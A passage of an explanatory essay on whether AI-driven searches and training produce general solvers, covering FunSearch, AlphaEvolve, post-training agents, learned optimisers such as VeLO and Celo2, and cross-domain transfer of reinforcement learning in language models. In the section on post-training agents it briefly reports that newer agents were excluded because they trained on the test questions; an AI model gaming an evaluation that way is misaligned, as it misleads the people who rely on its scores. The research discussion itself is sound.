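Neither CMA-ES nor the language model is better prepared for the next problem. CMA-ES finishes with a detailed statistical picture of these 14 settings on this network and GPU, but it starts from scratch on another network. (Ferreira and colleagues deliberately left out tuning methods that reuse what they learned from other tasks.) The language model contributes knowledge from its training, and the search does not change that knowledge.

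### When the answer is itself a small solver

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature*, searches for programs. A person supplies a scoring program and the outline of a solution, and leaves one crucial function for a language model to write. The system keeps the good versions of this function in a database. It repeatedly shows the model a few of them, asks for a better one, runs the result and stores it if it works. The database is divided into several groups of programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. The language model's weights don't change, so everything the search has gained is in the database.

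How widely a discovery applies depends on what the discovered function does. One of FunSearch's best-known results concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three positions along each of $n$ dimensions. The goal is to find the largest such set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians can build on that set, but it does not by itself give a record in nine dimensions.

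FunSearch also evolved a rule for bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The rule, a function that picks a bin for each item, beat standard rules on problems with as many as 100,000 items, far more than in the problems used to evolve it. Although the search optimised a single fixed score, it produced a small solver for a whole class of problems, which anyone can run without a language model.

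AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses the same approach on a larger scale. It also keeps a database of programs and their scores, but it can evolve whole programs rather than a single function. Google applied it to software for training its Gemini models, including a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chips) for multiplying matrices. The new kernel was 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time.

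This is the most direct case of a search on one problem helping to build a better solver, because Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs. The saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but it doesn't make the model better at inventing kernels unless Google spends it on something that does. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists AlphaEvolve's kernels and autoresearch's speed-ups among anecdotes about AI accelerating AI research. The label fits because people report successes like these without saying how many other attempts failed.

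### A method that did not carry over cleanly

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains how it scored them. The floor is the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

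$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", the models for which Anthropic would most need such a method.

Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but the method may have suited only the models and data in the test. A high score on that test can't rule this out. The results from Karpathy's agent could have had the same problem, but they were convincing because he checked them on a larger model. The 97% is good evidence that the agents can search well within a problem that people have chosen and know how to score, but much weaker evidence that they found a generally useful way to supervise strong models.

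### Rewriting the search method

A search can also produce changes to the search method. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) adds a second loop around Karpathy's. The inner loop makes 30 five-minute attempts to improve the training of a small language model. The outer loop reads the inner loop's code and record of attempts, then writes new code that changes how the inner loop searches.

The same DeepSeek model runs both loops. After every ten experiments, unless the search is over, it surveys search methods from other fields, picks the one that best addresses the current difficulty, writes a specification and writes the code. If the new code fails to load, the system restores the old version. Between these sessions, a simpler procedure runs after every five experiments. It can instruct the inner loop to leave some settings unchanged and focus on others.

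Qu and Lu ran four versions three times each. The figures are changes in bits per byte, so a more negative number is a larger improvement.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop alone | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| With guidance on settings | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| With guidance and new search code | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 |
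| With new search code but no guidance | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 |

On average, the full system improved the score five times as much as the inner loop alone. All four large gains came from discovering that a smaller batch size was much better. The inner loop alone never found this. It tried a larger batch, which worsened the score, and then kept repeating a few familiar proposals, in one case through 22 failures in a row. The guidance made things worse by freezing the batch size after the failed increase. In one successful run, the outer loop had written a tabu search, which keeps a list of recently tried settings and blocks the inner loop from returning to them.

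The bottom row undermines this explanation. Two of the runs in that row also found the smaller batch size, and Qu and Lu report that the new search code in that version had not been successfully applied or validated. If four lucky runs were distributed at random among the twelve, the full system would get at least two of them about 24% of the time. Qu and Lu acknowledge that three repeats are too few and suggest at least ten.

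The batch size is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. The original value seems to have suited an H100. Qu and Lu used a different GPU, on which smaller batches allowed more training steps in five minutes. Karpathy had needed to change the same setting in the opposite direction for his larger model. The tabu search is a better candidate for reuse because nothing in it refers to batch sizes or language models. But Qu and Lu tested it only on the task that prompted it, so they don't know whether it would help on others. They also did not let the outer loop rewrite its own code, which some other agents can do.

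### Agents that stick to their first plan

Even when an agent is free to try anything, it may explore very little. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out post-training, which turns a raw language model into one that answers questions well. It analyses 1,338 attempts across seven benchmarks, four models to train and three agent systems. Agents had ten hours on one GPU per attempt.

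Lim and colleagues separate an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as the learning rate, the data format and the fixing of bugs. Let $V(s,x)$ be the score from strategy $s$ with execution details $x$, let $V^*(s)$ be the best score that strategy $s$ can reach, and let $V^*$ be the best score that any strategy can reach. If an agent keeps its initial strategy $s_1$ throughout and its best score is $V_{\text{agent}}$, the shortfall is

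$$V^* - V_{\text{agent}} = \big[V^* - V^*(s_1)\big] + \big[V^*(s_1) - V_{\text{agent}}\big].$$

More work on execution can shrink only the second bracket. The first stays the same until the agent changes strategy.

The agents seldom changed strategy, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%). Their initial strategy also depended more on the agent than on the problem. For every combination of benchmark and model, Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of the model's weights to imitate example answers, while Codex CLI usually began by adjusting only a small number of weights. Although the search spaces were nominally enormous, each agent explored only a small part, close to its usual approach.

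A low rate of switching isn't necessarily a fault, since the first plan may be the best one. To find out, Lim and colleagues ran further experiments in which Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, trained a small Qwen model. They gave the agent a journal for its experiments, a library of advice drawn from public training software, and a second agent to diagnose problems. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap between the raw model and the official trained version, up from 49%. Almost all the benefit came from better execution. The first agent followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 about strategy. On one benchmark, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

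Lim and colleagues went back to the middle of completed runs and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. With the same remaining time, the redirected runs beat the originals on all three benchmarks tested, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its existing strategy every time. So the agent could carry out the better strategy but didn't choose it without help.

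The researchers ran the experiment only once per benchmark, and they chose when to switch and what to switch to. The experiment therefore shows that better strategies were available, but not how often an agent should switch. The researchers also left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5, because they gave erratic results or trained on the test questions, so the tendency to stay with one strategy may be weaker in later systems.

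The agent's own weights did not change, but it produced a trained language model that can attempt questions nobody used during the search. A search on one problem can therefore produce a fairly general solver, provided that the object being optimised is itself a solver. Whether training on one kind of question helps with other kinds is a separate question.

### A solver that improves from outside

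Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

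In autoresearch, an unchanged solver improves its solution, whereas Anthropic's test gives different models the same problem. Each model starts from the original code, so Mythos Preview did not inherit the speed-ups that Opus 4 had found. Its advantage over Opus 4 came from whatever Anthropic changed between the two models.

Claude models also improved at other work over a similar period, which suggests that the improvements to the models were broad rather than limited to one test. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. An edit that speeds up one training script, by contrast, is useful mainly to people who run similar scripts.

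The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it does not mean real training runs became 52 times faster. Scores on a fixed test of this kind also have a ceiling, because code can run only so fast on given hardware.

### Who can use what a search leaves behind

The answer to a single problem is useful mainly to people with the same problem or a larger version of it, and they have to check that it still works. Karpathy's edits passed such a check on a larger model, but the method that Anthropic's agents found did not pass cleanly. A rule or infrastructure can be used more widely. Anyone with items to pack can use FunSearch's rule, and Google can use a faster kernel whenever it trains a model that relies on it. Search methods such as Qu and Lu's tabu search could in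 principle help any agent, but someone has to try them on other problems first.

The record of a search may be its most widely useful product, because an agent can read it before starting a new search. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published about 10,000 logs from agents competing to train a small language model efficiently, along with the agents' notes. But agents currently seem to gain more from people's records than from their own. Prime Intellect found that its agents were very good at testing settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

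Notes help an agent only while it can read them. To improve the agent itself, someone has to turn the record into training data. Lim and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, doing this with pairs of runs that start from the same point, where one run continues with its strategy and the other switches. Training on many such pairs could teach a model when to switch strategies, and the model would then apply what it learned to searches on other problems.

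## Do learned optimisers work on problems they were not trained on?

In neural network training, an optimiser is the rule that sets how much each weight changes at every step. People designed nearly all the optimisers in common use, and a tuner usually picks one and adjusts its settings. Some researchers instead learn the rule from many training runs, which directly tests whether a search can produce a better solver. Learned optimisers have often worked on kinds of task they were not trained on, but they have done less well on models larger, and runs longer, than those used to train them.

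### Training an update rule

Let $w_t$ be a network's weights after $t$ steps, and $\ell(w_t)$ its loss, a measure of its error on the training examples. The gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t)$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Ordinary gradient descent therefore moves every weight the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\nabla\ell(w_t).$$

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A learned optimiser replaces the multiplication by $\alpha$ with a small neural network $U$, which has weights $\theta$ of its own:

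$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(\nabla\ell(w_t), \dots;\, \theta).$$

The dots stand for other inputs, such as averages of past gradients. For example, if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, $U$ can make the step smaller. $U$ usually applies the same calculation to every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

Training $U$ takes two loops. The inner loop keeps $\theta$ fixed and uses $U$ to train a network on one task $\tau$ for $N$ steps. The outer loop changes $\theta$ to lower the average final loss over a distribution of tasks $D$:

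$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D}\,[\,\ell_\tau(w_N(\theta))\,].$$

Here the learned optimiser is the solver and the outer loop is the improver. The outer loop searches a fixed space because it can change $\theta$ but not the design or inputs of $U$.

The outer loop also needs a gradient, but tracing the effect of $\theta$ through thousands of inner steps is unreliable because a tiny change in $\theta$ can alter the whole run. A common alternative, called evolution strategies, estimates the gradient by trial. It draws $P$ random changes $\epsilon_i$ of typical size $\sigma$, trains networks with each change added to $\theta$ and then subtracted from it, and compares the losses:

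$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta + \epsilon_i) - L(\theta - \epsilon_i)\big].$$

Every term needs at least two training runs, which makes the outer loop expensive.

### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimiser on a far larger scale than anyone had before. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. A program generated the training tasks by combining a type of network, a dataset, a loss and dimensions such as depth and width. The networks ranged from simple image classifiers to transformers, the type used in modern language models, and included other learned optimisers.

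For each block of weights in the network it is training, VeLO feeds summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed to a medium-sized network. That network's output sets the weights of a tiny second network, which calculates the step for each weight. This design lets VeLO vary the size of its steps over a run, and it learned to take small steps at the start and again near the end. Engineers normally choose such a schedule by hand, but VeLO's user supplies only the planned number of training steps.

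Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam, a popular hand-designed optimiser that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. They also compared it with NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, for which they tried 1,000 combinations of settings on each task.

| What was new | Test | Result for VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 83 small models | beat optimisers with a tuned learning rate on all 83, and NAdamW on over 85% |
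| Type of model | reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs | beat optimisers with a tuned learning rate and roughly equalled NAdamW |
| Type of learning | teaching a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by reinforcement learning | did worse than Adam |
| Size | vision transformer with 650 million weights | fell behind tuned Adam |
| Size | language model with 8 billion weights | unstable, and worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser |
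| Length | runs of more than 200,000 steps | became unreliable |

On about half of the 83 small models, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same loss. But each of these models could train in under an hour on one chip, and they resembled VeLO's training tasks. The 3D scenes are better evidence of transfer because VeLO had not trained on any tasks of that type.

VeLO transferred better to some new types of model than to larger versions of a type it was trained on. It failed on the 650-million-weight vision transformer, although its training tasks included smaller vision transformers. Very few of its training tasks had even 25 million weights, and none ran for more than 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO achieved more in 46,000 steps than the existing optimiser did in 184,000. When the planned length was 200,000 steps or more,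 it did worse than it had on shorter runs.

### An independent test

A learned optimiser has to help enough on new tasks to justify training it, since its makers have already solved the training tasks many times over. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) questioned whether VeLO could do this. They tested it on four standard tasks: classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. They compared it with Adam, NAdamW and three other hand-designed optimisers, all with default settings.

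For each task, Rezk and colleagues set a target loss or accuracy and measured how long each optimiser took to reach it. Adam reached all four targets for the training examples within the time limit, while VeLO reached only one. On held-out examples, VeLO reached three targets, NAdamW two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's held-out success was partly accidental. Several networks were overfitting, meaning that further progress on the training examples made them worse on new ones, so a slower optimiser had an advantage.

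They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because its behaviour depends on the planned number of steps the user enters. When they entered 75% of the steps that would fit within the time limit, VeLO reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. When they entered the full number, the results were reversed.

Four tasks are too few to settle how general VeLO is, and the two evaluations differ on a task they share. Metz and colleagues found VeLO worse than Adam on only one standard task, predicting properties of molecules, yet in the comparison by Rezk and colleagues VeLO achieved the lowest training loss on it. Metz and colleagues had used the best of 20 settings for Adam, which may explain the difference. The re-evaluation still damages the claim that VeLO was a general replacement for hand-designed optimisers, because the optimisers it was compared with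 had not been tuned for these tasks.

### Training on four tiny tasks

VeLO has trouble with large models, but another learned optimiser did well on one after training only on small networks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks used in its own training, and reached a lower loss than either VeLO or a well-tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam. It also beat both on a vision transformer over 50,000 steps, and roughly equalled AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

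Celo2 solves an easier problem than VeLO. It learns the direction of each update, but a person chooses the overall step size, and Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes on most new tasks. They report that an earlier version, which also learned how to vary the step size during a run, failed on large models. The best batch size depended on a model's size in Karpathy's experiments, and the best step size probably does too. A good direction probably depends on it less.

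Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size, so the learned network can't produce steps that are far too large on an unfamiliar model. In a simpler version of the optimiser, this lowered the loss on a small language model from 3.961 to 3.812. Randomly rescaling the weights of the networks used in training mattered more, as the loss was 4.417 without it. This rescaling changes the gradients, so training on four tasks exposes the optimiser to much more variety than it otherwise would. This fits the theorem that the variety of training tasks limits transfer, though the theorem doesn't cover optimisers like this one.

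But some of Celo2's success comes from parts that people designed. It borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, that adjusts the update to a whole table of weights so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon, which applies this step to an average of past gradients, with a version of Celo2 that differed only in applying it to the output of its learned network. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final loss was 3.3564 with Muon and 3.3559 with Celo2. The learned network worked on a very unfamiliar task, but it was hardly better than the simple average it replaced.

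Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, kept the same four types of tiny task and changed the outer loop. Normally every inner run starts from a fresh network, so the optimiser gets most of its practice on the early steps. Their method, ELO, saves the network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from a saved network, which gives the optimiser practice on the later steps where it tends to fail. Because this made training unstable, the learned optimiser begins by imitating a hand-designed one. The loss for the outer loop is

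$$(1-\alpha_t)\,\ell_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha_t\,\ell_{\text{task}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ now stands for a number that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The imitation loss measures how far the learned optimiser's updates differ from the expert's in direction and size. As $\alpha_t$ rises, the learned optimiser becomes free to depart from the expert.

With the change, a simple learned optimiser without Muon's step trained a vision transformer to 75.2% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, up from 32.1%. AdamW reached 74.0%. The types of task were the same, so a wider range of tasks can't explain the gain. Training on the later steps and imitating a reliable optimiser can improve transfer too.

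With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to it at 1.3 billion. The two wins are weaker evidence because neither task was fully held out. Huang and colleagues used the 30-million-weight model to compare experts for the optimiser to imitate, and chose the 80% figure using results on the 124-million-weight model. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Failure on large models no longer seems inevitable, as it did with VeLO, but a learned optimiser's lead on small models still doesn't reliably carry over to larger ones.

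### Lion, a rule found by searching programs

An update rule can also be a short formula instead of a neural network. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search through an infinite space of programs, somewhat like AlphaEvolve's, that produced an optimiser called Lion. Its rule, leaving out a small pull of the weights towards zero, is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta m_t + (1-\beta)\nabla\ell(w_t)\big).$$

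Here $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, and $\beta$ sets how much that average counts relative to the current gradient. The sign function keeps only whether the result is positive or negative, so every weight moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is 0.001 or 10. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

The search that found the Lion optimiser scored candidates on proxy tasks, which take less compute than the target tasks they stand in for. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* names the large gap between proxy and target tasks as one of the main difficulties, but reports that Lion works well across network designs, datasets and tasks. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes Lion's results as better than or comparable to those of Adam and related optimisers on several large vision and language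 tasks.

Lion's simplicity may help it transfer to new problems. Its formula, with one average and one sign, can hold much less detail specific to the proxy tasks than a neural network can. People can also read the formula and work out when it might fail. But discovering Lion didn't improve the program search that found it, and users still have to choose a learning rate.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

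In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and learns from the rewards it receives. The learning rule is harder to design than an ordinary optimiser because a game may give a reward only after hundreds of moves, and the rule must determine which moves led to it. In standard methods, the agent predicts quantities that people have defined, such as the total reward it can expect after a move, and uses these predictions to adjust its behaviour.

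*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a way to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. A rule learned this way, using only toy environments, had some success on Atari games. *disco rl*, by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), summarises a later and much larger project at Google DeepMind, which they published in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, learns the loss itself, whereas VeLO is given a loss and learns what steps to take to reduce it.

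A DiscoRL agent produces a policy, which determines its actions, and several extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A second network, the meta-network, takes these outputs and the rewards and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from its loss. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn from the same meta-network. An outer loop measures how well they do and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it would do better. Once the meta-network has been trained, it can be used to train new agents in other environments.

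Some of the extra predictions came to anticipate large rewards, and others how uncertain the agent would later be about which action to take. Nobody had specified these quantities, so the search found part of the method as well as good settings for it.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then used it unchanged to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They discovered a second version, Disco103, on all three sets, so ProcGen and DMLab-30 could not serve as held-out tests for it. They therefore tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

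DiscoRL reportedly beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks it was not trained on. It worked when the agent's observations and possible actions were very different from those in the environments used to discover it. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data, so the evidence covers transfer to larger scale as well as to new games.

Performance improved as the number, variety and complexity of the discovery environments grew, and as agents gathered more experience. We would expect this if varied environments force the rule to rely on structure that many of them share. However, comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't isolate the effect of variety, because Disco103 also used more environments and the added ones were harder. A cleaner experiment would change only how much the environments differ, keeping their number, their difficulty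 and the total experience constant.

All the tests were also games or simulated worlds, so they are weak evidence of how DiscoRL would perform on, for example, training a language model to write proofs. The results come from the team that built the system, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a severe lack of comparisons between methods for learning such rules. Oh and colleagues have released their code and the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can run their own tests.

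### Using one learned optimiser to train another

The outer loop is a training run, and it normally uses Adam or a similar optimiser to change $\theta$. A good learned optimiser could in principle be used instead, to train its own successor. Metz and colleagues compare this to a compiler translating its own source code, where a compiler is a program that translates code for a computer to run. Earlier learned optimisers were too unreliable to replace hand-designed ones in the outer loop, so the researchers tried again with VeLO.

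VeLO was first used to train small learned optimisers, each of which had to train a network on a single image task. With gradients from evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third, meaning that the loss grew out of control. With gradients backpropagated through the inner training steps, it matched or beat Adam in all five cases, though less stably. On a mixture of four small image tasks, VeLO matched Adam when training a simple learned optimiser, but diverged when training one with its own two-level design. Averaging over four times as many runs per step made VeLO more stable, but it still did worse than Adam.

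Metz and colleagues repeated VeLO's full-scale training on about 4,000 machines, using VeLO as the outer-loop optimiser. The loss fell at first, but the training then diverged. At the same scale, VeLO kept improving an older, simpler learned optimiser. They called this result promising but could not study it carefully because of the cost. They concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach".

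The learned optimiser VeLO has trained other learned optimisers. In a few small cases, it produced a better optimiser for a narrow task than Adam did in the same number of steps, which counts as improving a solver. But none of the resulting optimisers was better than VeLO at VeLO's own task, so none could start a second round of improvement. This was the case even though VeLO's training tasks had included other learned optimisers.

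In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW in the outer loop. But their optimisers take less than seven GPU-hours to train, so trying the same experiment with a newer learned optimiser would take very little compute.

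## Does training a language model on one kind of problem improve it on others?

A learned optimiser usually starts from random weights and gets most of its ability from its training tasks, whereas a language model has already learned from a huge body of text before any training on a subject such as mathematics. Narrow training might therefore help a language model broadly by bringing out skills it already has, or it might damage those skills. Experiments since 2025 have found both effects, sometimes with the same training problems.

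Engineers have two common ways to train a language model further. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model learns from its own attempts. The other is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce worked answers from another source, often a stronger model.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw model with 14 billion weights. For SFT, they trained it on worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those that reached the right answer. For RLVR, the only feedback was whether the model's own final answer was correct. The table gives scores in per cent on one mathematics test and on all eight tests from other fields.

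| Test | Subject | Raw model | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
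| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting false answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RLVR improved the model on all eight tests outside mathematics, while SFT improved it on only two. At face value, this is strong evidence that training on one subject can help with many others.

The size of the benefit is much less certain, because one test, ACPBench, accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on science, programming, planning and medicine. The score on that test rose by 54.7 points, from 10.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the same raw model on ACPBench and got 54.3%, more than 40 points higher than the earlier starting score. After their own mathematics training, it scored 66.1%, almost the same as in the earlier study, so the two studies'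 results differ mainly in the starting score.

The most likely explanation is that the model learns to format its answers correctly. Before reinforcement learning, a model may be able to answer a planning question but not in a form that the scoring program can read. Reinforcement learning quickly corrects this because unreadable answers earn no reward. Learning to format answers is useful and carries over to other subjects, but it is different from learning to plan.

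This problem also affects the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use, the transferability index. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average of } (\text{new score} - \text{old score})/\text{old score on other tests}}{\text{the same average on mathematics tests}}.$$

The individual scores are a better guide than the index, because a very low starting score inflates the relative gain. The RLVR model has an index of about 80 on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench. Another SFT model, trained on shorter solutions, has an index of 741.5 even though it got worse on two of the four tests.

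### The same problems with a different model

Cheng and colleagues took essentially the same set of roughly 48,000 mathematics problems and used RLVR to train two models on it. The models were Qwen3-14B-Base again and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights. Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
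|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

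The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 and Gemma on four. A few of these changes are smaller than one point and could easily be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the larger changes in planning, tool use and common sense about time.

The two models differ in their earlier training as well as their family. The Qwen model was a base model, whereas Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions. Gemma had less to gain from learning how to answer, and it gained much less in mathematics. A fairer comparison would start both models from the same stage of training.

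Even for Qwen, the two studies found conflicting results on some tests. Mathematics training raised the HaluEval score from 35.7% to 40.7% in the earlier study but lowered it from 35.8% to 29.1% in the later one. IFEval scores also moved in opposite directions. The two studies used nearly the same raw model and problems, so changes of this size must depend on the details of training and testing.

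Transfer was also harder to forecast than progress in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. The mathematics scores alone would have given little indication of performance in other areas.

### Which subjects benefit

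How much a model improves in a subject may depend on how well it already knows that subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe GURU, their collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will output) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained separate copies of two raw Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on a single domain.

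In the GURU study, scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on almost any kind of problem, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training on that same domain. Similarity between subjects doesn't explain this pattern very well, since learning to write code did little to help models predict what code will output. The study proposes that the models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning, so training on any domain could draw out what they knew. On this account, they knew less about logic puzzles and had to learn the skill itself.

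That is plausible, but the difficulty of the tests could also explain some of these results. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores most on the easy tests and much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Some of the raw models' lowest scores were also on tests in the less familiar domains. Separating the two explanations would require testing models on easy unfamiliar problems and hard familiar ones.

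The study also found that training that does better on the narrow objective can transfer less well to other problems. The 7-billion-weight model trained for up to 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. The hard set raised its score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from 52.1% to 58.4%. But its score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. Anyone choosing training problems by their effect on mathematics would have picked the hard set without noticing the lower programming score.

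(Training on a mixture of all six domains did about as well in each as training on that domain alone, or better.)

### Rewards that carry no information

A model can improve at mathematics even when the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are right. The GURU study describes several such findings by other researchers. Shao and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains with random rewards, and even with rewards for wrong answers. Others obtained them by training on a single example, or by training the model to be more certain of its own output without using any correct answers. These effects are often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

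A random reward can't teach a model any mathematics, so gains of this sort must come from something the model could already do, perhaps a habit, such as working step by step, that the raw model uses inconsistently. This makes it hard to interpret transfer in Qwen models. If mathematics training makes a Qwen model better at science, the model may have learned something from the mathematics, or the training may have strengthened a habit that a random reward would have strengthened too. A control run with random rewards, scored on the same science questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

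Contaminated tests have a similar effect. Models train on text from the internet, which includes many published test questions and answers. If a model has already read a test, further training may only help it recall the answers. The GURU study reports signs of this in its own data. On some problems, a weak model reproduced the listed answer more often than a much stronger one. These answers often seemed wrong, and the researchers suspect that the weak model had memorised them.

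Contamination is a particular problem for studies of transfer, because a model may have seen a subject in its original training text even if its latest training left that subject out. Problems newly generated by a program are safer. The GURU paper tested models on a new set of zebra puzzles, in which the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues. Two 7-billion-weight models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1% or less, while the model trained on the GURU dataset, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Even after mathematics training, then, both models were almost unable to solve logic puzzles that they could not have memorised.

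### New ability or better odds?

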